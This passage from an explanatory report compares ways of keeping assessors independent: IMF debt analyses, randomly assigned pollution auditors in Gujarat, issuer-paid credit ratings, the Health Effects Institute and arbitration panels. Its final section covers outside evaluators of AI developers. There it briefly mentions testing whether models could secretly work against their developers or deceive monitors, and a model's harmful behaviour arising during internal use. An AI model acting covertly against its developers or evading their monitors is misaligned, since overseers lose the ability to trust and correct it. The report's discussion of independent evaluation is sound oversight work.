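Reformers who can't replace the assessor can still try to make more of its work public. By 2024 the IMF and World Bank routinely published their analyses of most low-income countries. Hurley found the latest analyses for 67 countries online, and named four whose governments hadn't authorised full publication, including Mozambique and Bangladesh. For countries with market access, the IMF removed the final risk rating and its conclusion about near-term sustainability before publishing. It feared that bad news could cut a country off from borrowing. Hurley doubts this, because investors already follow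 these countries closely.

Secrecy is tightest during a restructuring, when the verdict matters most. The IMF generally keeps the draft analysis confidential until its board endorses it, though staff can share some information with creditors earlier. The fear is that early disclosure would lead investors to pull out their money, or to sell their bonds cheaply to funds that specialise in suing governments.

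Parties who agree on little else want to see the analysis sooner. Bondholders want to comment before it is final. Chinese officials complain that official creditors must promise their support before they know how much relief the analysis requires. Campaigners want it published when IMF staff and the government reach a provisional agreement, so that the country's parliament and public can debate it before the IMF's board votes. They admit that this could unsettle markets twice, first at the provisional agreement and again if the board changes the terms, but think the public debate is worth that risk.

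If only creditors see a draft early, they can lobby for assumptions that reduce their losses, while the people who would pay higher taxes don't know there is anything to contest. Publishing the draft to everyone at once seems fairer than the IMF's case-by-case sharing.

The campaigners also want staff to publish the completed spreadsheet with every analysis and explain the main assumptions in words. Readers could then change the growth rate and see whether the conclusion changes. Hurley reports that completed spreadsheets for low-income countries are already available online, though the brief in Creamer Media describes the coverage as partial. Readers can use a spreadsheet to find the assumption that decides the result, but they can't tell from it whether staff chose that assumption under pressure. Both Hurley and the campaigners conclude that openness can't fully remove doubts about bias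 while a creditor does the assessment.

### Separating the forecast from the politics

Some of the most important assumptions are political. In 2021 the IMF and World Bank called Ghana's debt sustainable on condition that the government carried out its budget plan rigorously. Within about a year, Ghana conceded that it needed a comprehensive restructuring. Kenya's debt was also judged sustainable in 2021, partly because its government had promised to reform spending and taxes. In 2024 a popular uprising against the tax measures disrupted the programme. Both verdicts were presented as economic forecasts, but they depended on predictions about what a government could get its people to accept.

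Henning would have staff write out such predictions separately, with reasons, so that readers could judge them and check them later. He also suggests consulting outside experts on a country's politics. For the largest loans, one team could argue that the debt is sustainable and another that it isn't, before judges drawn from management. The debate is a good idea, but management is a poor choice of judge because, in Argentina's case, management kept asking staff to rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

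To guard against optimism more simply, World Bank economists have proposed using the debt and budget figures available at the time of the assessment instead of forecasting the budget. The assessment then excludes promised savings that never arrive, but also those that the government later delivers.

Henning also wants a clearer separation between staff and the board. If the board overrides staff doubts about a loan, as it did for Argentina in 2003, it shouldn't ask staff to adjust the figures. The campaigners also want protection for employees who expose pressure from the board or senior management, and a prize for the staff who make the best forecasts, to counter habitual optimism.

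Whistleblower protection addresses the problem more directly than prizes do, because an employee can report a request to change the figures on the day it arrives. A prize can reward a forecast of next year's exports, but the judges would have to wait a decade to assess a ten-year forecast, and its author may have changed jobs by then. Protection only helps when someone has asked for a change, though, and staff who know which answer their institution prefers may supply it without being asked.

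## Does it matter who appoints and pays the assessor?

IMF staff who give an unwelcome verdict on a country's debt will normally keep their jobs, but an auditor in private practice who gives one may lose the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections weren't enforcing the legal limits. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, then reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

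The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But auditors competed on price. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements and writing down plausible numbers.

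With the regulator's help, the economists ran an experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 came under new rules, which changed four things:

1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. This covered a proper audit and a small profit.
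3. Independent engineering colleges made back-checks. Their staff returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when one would come. If each factory has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings at ten factories has about an 11% chance of never being checked.

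Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported 93% of readings for particles in chimney smoke as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

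| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False "compliant" readings, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks of particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The first row gives the gap between how often auditors reported compliance and how often the back-checks found it. The new rules reduced that gap by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

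Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Firms that invented numbers under the old rules took real measurements where the new rules gave them a reason to, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

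About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. A standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary, and for organic waste in water it was about 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 would be about 43 milligrams, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Much of the average difference came from a few factories under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, but they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had long records of violations.

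The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator's penalties gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up when audits became more honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it more than tenfold.

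### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show the effect of any single change. They had too few factories to test each separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have kept winning business despite occasional back-checks. Without back-checks, a factory could have bribed whichever auditor it got. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee couldn't have afforded to take the measurements.

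Pay for accuracy is the easiest part to examine separately, because it started a year after the rest. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules drifted downwards, probably because the factories were becoming cleaner. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. It did not jump at the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers had also just reassigned the auditors and shown them how the scoring formula would have treated their first-year readings, which may also have contributed to the jump.

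Gujarat's old system was also so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. Reform would help less in a market with more honest auditors, so the 80% reduction in false reports is not a good guide to what to expect elsewhere.

The regulator kept much of the design. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, reports that in 2012 the Gujarat board's leaders approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors, and that the board put these measures into practice in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects could weaken over time, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

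In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules, which provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance. Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that the ministry left the fees and the method of random assignment to later guidelines. Gujarat's experience suggests that both matter a great deal.

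### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. Issuers now usually pay for ratings.

An issuer can shop for a rating by finding out what grade several agencies would give and hiring the most generous one. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies independently gets the grade right half the time, one step too high a quarter of the time, and one step too low the other quarter. An issuer that picks an agency at random gets too high a grade 25% of the time. If the issuer sees all three grades and publishes only the best, it gets too high a grade 58% of the time. AI developers who test many versions of a chatbot and publish only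 the best score benefit in the same way. Agencies that lose business to generous rivals then have a reason to become more generous. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, thinks there is ample evidence that this happens, but doubts that ending payment by issuers would improve ratings.

S&P's change of model allows a fairly good test of whether payment matters. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. An improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds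 that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The increase reduced issuers' interest costs by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for an average bond.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same changes at Moody's and S&P and reports that both agencies' default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. An agency that earns more can hire more analysts, and a company may show more of its accounts to an agency it has hired.

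Comparisons between present-day agencies are just as mixed. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, and worse at ranking borrowers by risk. Moody's ratings were steadier, but its reluctance to change them didn't fully explain the delay. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

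Agencies differ in size, methods and staff as well as in who pays them, so simply comparing two agencies' ratings can't isolate the effect of payment. Testing whether one agency is more generous where it has more to gain, as Jiang and colleagues did, is more informative. Strobl and Xia did something similar with recent ratings, in a study whose summary appears in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*. They found that S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did when S&P's conflict of interest was greater, for example when the company had a new chief executive or S&P had rated fewer of the company's past bonds. Egan-Jones has an interest in this finding but didn't produce it.

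On balance, agencies seem to give higher ratings when issuers pay them and there is business to win. For ordinary corporate bonds the effect looks modest, and much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. The studies don't show that ratings would be more accurate overall if investors paid instead.

### Why the US didn't create a board to assign raters

The 2008 financial crisis involved a different kind of security, structured finance products, which banks build from pools of mortgages or other loans. Many received very good ratings and then lost much of their value. Senator Al Franken proposed that a public board choose which agency would rate each new product. Issuers could still have paid for the rating, but they could no longer have chosen the rater. In the example with three honest agencies, a board choosing at random would reduce the share of inflated grades from 58% to 25%.

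Congress included a conditional version in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had two years to report on the idea and was then to create an assignment system as it thought "necessary or appropriate" (U.S. Code, 2010). It could choose an alternative if it decided that this would serve the public and investors better (Chapman and Cutler, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*).

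Opponents argued that assignment might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. Anthony Randazzo of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the SEC that assignment was highly engineered and therefore vulnerable to unintended consequences. He preferred more competition, including a way for outside firms to challenge a published rating and build a reputation by being right.

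The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012. The law firm Orrick summarises its three options: an assignment system, new ways of paying agencies, and changes to an existing rule that lets agencies see an issuer's data even if the issuer hasn't hired them. The staff didn't recommend any of them. They proposed a roundtable of supporters and critics, and advised more research before the SEC decided how to carry out the provision. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) took this as a sign of doubt. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but didn't create the board.

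Some evidence supports Randazzo's preference for competition. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014) summarises a study which found that after Egan-Jones began rating companies that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk and investors reacted more strongly to them. Somewhat like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, Egan-Jones gave everyone a second measurement to compare with the first. But it could do this only because investors were willing to pay for its ratings.

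### Investors have interests too

An investor who already owns a company's bonds gains if an agency raises the bonds' rating, just as the company does. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) found that participants playing analysts tended to favour their clients' investment positions when they rated a company, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinise the rating. The participants were business students, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), and professional analysts might resist this bias better because they have careers to protect. But the concern isn't purely hypothetical, since the SEC penalised Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know what its clients owned.

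Oxford Business Law Blog's *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes another problem, which is that investors may themselves want inflated ratings. Regulators use ratings to judge how safe an investor's holdings are, and an insurance company, for instance, may have to keep more capital in reserve if it owns poorly rated bonds. It may therefore welcome an inflated rating on a risky bond that pays high interest, even though it would bear part of any loss. The insurer and the agency then mislead the regulator together.

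So having lenders pay instead of borrowers would replace one bias with another. In sovereign debt, an assessor paid by bondholders would be no more neutral than one paid by the government. The pool in Gujarat avoided both biases because neither the factories nor anyone harmed by pollution paid the auditors. But a permanent pool needs steady funding, and whoever provides it gains some influence unless opposing parties contribute together or the law fixes the amount.

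### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

An agency with a record of bad ratings should eventually lose the attention of investors, leaving issuers no reason to hire it. Duflo and colleagues think reputation restrains assessors more in markets with a few large, well-known ones, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Reputation might also help explain why S&P outperformed Egan-Jones in Qin and Zhou's comparison, since S&P has more to lose from a scandal.

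But reputation only works if the people relying on a verdict notice when it's wrong. Strobl and Xia found no sign that bond prices allowed for S&P's conflicts of interest, which suggests that investors didn't know about them. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang's study of how one agency rated complex securities before the crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Someone at the agency evidently had better information than its published ratings contained. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a widespread view that neither reputation nor the fear of penalties deters the agencies enough, and points to the legal settlements that S&P and Moody's later reached.

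The customer may also want a pass more than an accurate answer. In Gujarat, an ordinary auditor benefited most from a reputation for leniency, because factories needed a report that would satisfy the regulator. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, makes a similar point about bonds. In its model, reputation normally keeps ratings sound, and it argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than the choice of who pays. If that's right, then as long as a good grade brings legal advantages, changing who pays will help less than its supporters hope.

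Stricter oversight may achieve some of the benefits of changing who pays the assessor. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) looks at US rating agencies around the regulatory reforms of 2002–2006. Before 2002, agencies paid by investors tended to change their ratings first, and those paid by issuers followed. After 2002, each group sometimes led the other. The reforms are a plausible cause, but the agencies may also have been reacting to their embarrassment over Enron, an energy company they had rated a safe investment until days before its bankruptcy in 2001.

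### What keeps an assigned assessor careful?

If a board assigns work regardless of quality, an assessor has less reason to do it well. Lucas raises a similar objection to abolishing issuer payment, which would remove an agency's incentive to inflate its ratings but wouldn't automatically give it a reason to make them accurate. Assignment could even protect incompetent agencies that no informed client would choose.

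In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues used back-checks to identify careless auditors, and a bonus scheme paid accurate ones up to 50% more. Reporting was already better in the first year, before pay depended on accuracy. Auditors may have expected to lose future assignments if their work was careless, so a board might improve reporting just by recording how accurate each assessor is. The board could also let an assessor stay with the same client for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits, where it takes time to learn a company's books.

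Scoring is much harder when the assessor makes a forecast. The engineers could measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure a bond's chance of default. Suppose an agency says that 2% of a group of 100 bonds will default within a year, and the true risk is 4%. If the bonds default independently, there is still a 23% chance that two or fewer will default, and the agency will look accurate or even too cautious. Real bonds tend to default together in a recession, so a single good year is even weaker evidence that the forecast was right.

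A bonus for correct forecasts about countries' debt would mostly reward luck, because there are far fewer countries than corporate bonds and it takes longer to find out whether a forecast was right. It makes more sense to pay for accuracy on the facts behind a forecast, such as how much a government already owes, because a second team can check those within weeks.

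## Can opposed parties share one assessor?

Gujarat's auditors became more honest after the factories lost the power to choose and pay them. Excluding the parties requires someone else to fund the assessor, and few disputes have an outsider willing to pay for long. The alternative is to give both sides a role. American regulators and carmakers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a research organisation, since 1980, and in many international arbitrations each side names one of the three arbitrators.

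### A research institute with two paymasters

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms, and each side's research mostly served to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". The companies risked paying for tests that the EPA wouldn't believe, so the head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed to set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) together. Greenbaum was HEI's president when he wrote the paper.

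The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee selects studies by competition. A separate Review Committee examines the results and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes alongside them. The committees are presumably separate because scientists who have picked a study and followed it for years may want it to succeed. HEI publishes all results, whichever side they help, and takes no position on policy. Its board worries that if HEI backed a rule, people would read its later findings as support for that rule.

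Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) may not select, oversee or review its studies, but they influence which questions it investigates, because it consults them on the research plan it renews every five years. The *HEI Conflicts of Interest policy* also allows sponsors' employees to sit on advisory committees that have no say over individual studies.

The ban on reviewing has an exception. HEI lets people linked to sponsors act as outside reviewers of its special reports if they have unique expertise. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists employees of ExxonMobil's biomedical arm, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, all of which fund HEI, among the peer reviewers of work for its energy programme. Sponsors' employees therefore play some part in review, though outside reviewers can only comment.

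### Rechecking two studies of air pollution and death

In 1997 the EPA introduced limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. It relied partly on two studies that compared death rates among adults in more and less polluted cities. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 people for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 people in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989.

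Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists challenged the findings. Critics suspected that the studies hadn't fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements couldn't show the effects of long exposure. They wanted to see the original data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to include its study.

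The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the arrangements in detail. HEI's board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work, excluding anyone who had worked on the two studies but not everyone who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had already published criticisms of the kind the reanalysis was meant to test. Another critic, Frederick Lipfert, sat on the project's advisory board.

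Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked whether applicants had close ties to the original researchers, had done research meant to advance a position on the new limits, or had helped write the EPA's own review of the science. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 the parties signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team got complete access, but it had to set up a secure computing facility and return or dispose of every copy when the project ended. Nobody could pass on the data without the original researchers' written consent. Those researchers explained their methods and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis. The critics could therefore have the studies checked without getting the study participants' records.

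Auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records. They found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, none of which materially changed the results. Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations. The middle columns below show how much higher the death rate was in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

| Study | Original | Reanalysis | Original, per 10 micrograms | Reanalysis, per 10 micrograms |
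|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% | 13% | 14% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% | 7% | 7% |

The last two columns give the increase in the death rate for every 10 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, so that the two studies can be compared. This assumes that each extra microgram raises the death rate by the same proportion. On this scale, the studies' results differ by a factor of about two, much more than either differs from its reanalysis.

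The team also tested whether the association held up when they allowed for other factors. Physical activity, lung function and marital status made little difference. Allowing for the decline in particle pollution over the years weakened the Six Cities result substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, the association shrank when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

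Krewski's team concluded that more than one component of polluted air may be responsible for the deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this type can establish a cause. The reanalysis supported the original estimates, which helped the EPA, but a company could cite the findings on sulphur dioxide to question the focus on fine particles.

It's harder to tell whether the critics accepted the verdict. HEI writes in its annual report that the reanalysis "was applauded as a landmark", but it is praising its own work and names no opponent who changed their mind. Researchers did keep using the data, and Krewski later extended the follow-up to 18 years in *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, again for HEI.

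The dispute over fine particles also continued. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the change, according to HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026). The EPA's objection was to the dollar figures, not to Harvard's records. The reanalysis may well have settled whether the original researchers had calculated correctly, but people who agree on a death rate can still disagree about how much to spend on lowering it.

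### HEI's finances in 2025 and 2026

HEI has typically received about half its funds from the EPA and half from the motor industry. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The accounts don't show how much of the industry money went to that programme, but if all of it did, the EPA's share of the two contributions fell from 45% to 30%.

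In total, however, the EPA paid HEI about 10% more than the year before, because its contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. HEI Energy, an affiliate with the same structure as HEI, carries out this research into oil and gas production. Its funders include the EPA, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil (HEI Energy, *Sponsors*).

HEI spent $2.5 million more than it took in that year, and $2.2 million more the year before. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million, and two more years like these would use up most of them. It had new studies due to start in 2026, under a research plan that runs to 2030.

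Its position within the EPA also looks weaker. In July 2025 the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, confirmed plans to dissolve its Office of Research and Development (Reilly, 2025, *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence*). The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists that office among its backers on its *HEI Sponsors* page. Zeldin confirmed the plans after HEI's financial year had ended, so his confirmation doesn't by itself explain the fall in grants.

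### Panels in which each side names a member

Arbitration involves the parties more directly in choosing the assessor. If an investor claims that a government has seized its mine, the investor typically names one arbitrator and the government names another. A third, chosen by agreement or by an arbitration institution, presides. All three are supposed to be impartial.

It is hard to tell from past cases whether being appointed by one side biases an arbitrator. When an arbitrator votes for the side that named him, the appointment may have swayed him, or that side may have named him because he already thought that way. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Sergio Puig calls these the affiliation effect and the selection effect, and warns that people often confuse them.

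Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to test whether arbitrators favour the party that appoints them. They surveyed arbitration professionals around the world and assigned them at random to different versions of an appointment. Some were told which party had appointed them, while others weren't told who had chosen them. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in their answers should come from knowing who the appointer was rather than from views they already held. The arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them. Puig thinks this can happen even to an arbitrator who is trying to be neutral.

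The survey answers didn't affect anyone's fee or next appointment, so the effect could be stronger in real cases. It could also be weaker, since a real arbitrator has to persuade at least one colleague and usually has to give reasons.

Bias in individual arbitrators doesn't necessarily distort the panel's decision. Suppose all three would award the investor $50 million if they were unbiased, but their appointments push the investor's arbitrator up to $70 million and the government's down to $30 million. Neither can get a majority without the presiding arbitrator, so the award will probably end up close to her $50 million, even if one of them leans much further than the other. The presiding arbitrator then largely decides the award, and her two colleagues make sure she hears both cases, much as in the theory of consulting opposed experts.

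The panel is more vulnerable when only one side's arbitrator is biased. Suppose that honest estimates would be $45 million for the presiding arbitrator, $50 million for the investor's and $55 million for the government's, so the middle figure is $50 million. If the investor's arbitrator pushes for $70 million instead, he and the government's honest arbitrator can outvote the presiding arbitrator and settle on $55 million. The government would then pay $5 million more because only the investor had appointed a partisan. Each side therefore has a reason to appoint a partisan if it expects the other to do so.

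One remedy is to let each party choose an arbitrator without telling the arbitrators who chose them. The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), an American organisation, offers this under its rules. Davis, a lawyer at the arbitration firm Aceris, calls it a possible compromise but expects difficulties with interviewing candidates and challenging arbitrators. Blinding should reduce the affiliation effect, but it can't remove the selection effect, because each side still picks someone whose views it likes. Arbitrators may also guess who chose them. One who has received 90% of his past appointments from investors can be fairly confident that an investor has chosen him again.

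Some critics would go further and have an institution choose all three arbitrators. This would deal with both effects, provided both sides trust the institution. But arbitrators who all come from one institution's list may think alike and challenge each other less. A losing party may also find the result harder to accept if no one it trusted took part in the discussion.

### Agreeing on everyone or choosing one each

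HEI's sponsors have to agree on one board, while each party to an arbitration chooses its own arbitrator. Suppose nine candidates are ranked from most sympathetic to regulators to most sympathetic to industry. If each side can reject three, the middle three remain. If each side instead names its favourite, the choices will probably come from opposite ends. Joint agreement selects moderates, but if the sides can reject any number of candidates, there may be none left.

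| | HEI | Three-member panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Both sides agree on the board, which picks the scientists | Each side names one member, and a third presides |
| Payment | EPA and industry, traditionally about half each | Usually both sides, though the loser may have to repay the winner |
| Evidence | New studies, or data that the owners agree to share | Mostly what the two sides submit |
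| Publication | All results, with a commentary | Often confidential |
| Consequences | Regulators decide | A binding award |

HEI can appoint moderates because it rarely has to settle anything by a deadline. The reanalysis took about three years from Harvard's request to publication, and by then the EPA had long since issued the limits that started the argument. Its findings were meant to inform the agency's next review. An arbitration panel has to decide who owes what, and the parties would be unlikely to give it that power without some say in choosing its members.

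### The conditions for a shared assessor

Both designs require each side to have someone who can speak for it. The EPA and a group of vehicle makers can negotiate over a board, and Hermann Abs could settle Indonesia's debts because he had relatively few governments to persuade. People who live near a refinery are harder to represent. They have no vote on HEI's board and depend on the EPA to look after their interests.

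An election can change what the EPA wants. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) argues that the EPA's January decision could expose communities to more pollution, including the disproportionately Black ones beside Louisiana's petrochemical plants. The EPA replied that it would still consider the effects on health without giving them a dollar value. If the regulator and the industry came to want the same verdict, HEI's two funders would no longer be opposed.

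Each side must also be able to pay or appoint the assessor. HEI lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. Even if they supplied all $5.3 million of the industry money, each would pay less than $300,000 on average. A residents' association couldn't match that, and a small country may struggle to pay its half of a long arbitration. A donor can pay for the weaker side, but the assessor may then feel obliged to the donor.

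Finally, each side has to be worse off without a verdict. This was true in the dispute over the two pollution studies. The critics couldn't get the data, Harvard was under pressure to break its promise to the participants, and the EPA had limits to defend. It isn't true of every dispute. Suppose a delay costs a government $10 million a month in lost investment, while its creditor collects interest on the unpaid debt and expects to be repaid eventually. The creditor can reject one assessor after another and wait for a better offer.

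### When one side withdraws

Arbitration handles withdrawal better because the parties usually commit to it in a contract or treaty before they know what they will dispute. If one of them later refuses to name an arbitrator, an institution or a court can normally name one instead. The panel can also rule in that party's absence, though the winner may still have trouble collecting the money.

HEI has nothing comparable, since its sponsors give voluntarily. If the EPA stopped paying, the scientists could go on working to the same standards, but the public would see an institute funded by car and oil companies. A rule that both sides must contribute equally would prevent this, but it could greatly reduce HEI's funding. If HEI had applied such a rule to its air pollution grants and industry contributions in the year to June 2025, it would have had to turn away about $3 million from industry,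 and would then have lost two dollars for every dollar the EPA withheld. Sponsors could instead pay for the whole five-year plan in advance, before anyone knew the results, so that neither could punish an unwelcome finding until the next plan.

Paying in advance wouldn't make a sponsor use the research. The EPA could pay its full half of HEI's costs and still assign no dollar value to the deaths that cleaner air prevents when it evaluates a new rule.

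## Who checks AI developers' risk claims today, and on what terms?

An AI developer can choose its assessors by itself, whereas the EPA and the carmakers have to agree on who runs HEI. Experts see the developer's control over this choice as a threat to the assessors' independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The assessors judge risk claims, which are a developer's statements about what its AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards prevent it from doing. Two examples are "Our model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon" and "Our monitors would notice if the model tried to deceive us".

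Among the organisations that worked with Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, or were arranging to, are these seven:

| Assessor | Kind of organisation | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Anthropic's risks and practices; OpenAI's largest training run and its monitors |
| Apollo Research | Research company | Whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against it |
| Transluce | Research lab | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |
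| Goodfire | Research company | What happens inside OpenAI's models during training |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a consultancy | Anthropic's models, under a planned partnership |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | New models before release, with the developers' consent |

### Tests shortly before release

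The first such checks were informal. ARC Evals, which became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group as saying it couldn't reliably judge the dangers of the released model until it had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks).

By 2025 the tests were broader. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams used their own methods to test early versions of GPT-5 for deception, hacking skills and the ability to plan laboratory work. METR measured how long a task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recounts how the UK government had been building its own large testing team since November 2023. Developers still decided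 whom to invite and for how long. Some assessors had more than twenty working days, while others had less than a week or no access before release.

An assessor who arrives that late may never test the version the public gets. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked serious attempts to misuse it for hacking. The UK institute couldn't properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The institute doesn't depend on developers' fees or donations, so its funding didn't cause this weakness.

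Testing before release can also come too late. Developers first use new models internally for weeks or months, and a model with access to the company's computers can do damage during that time. METR made this argument in January 2025. Apollo Research repeated it in September 2026 and said that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

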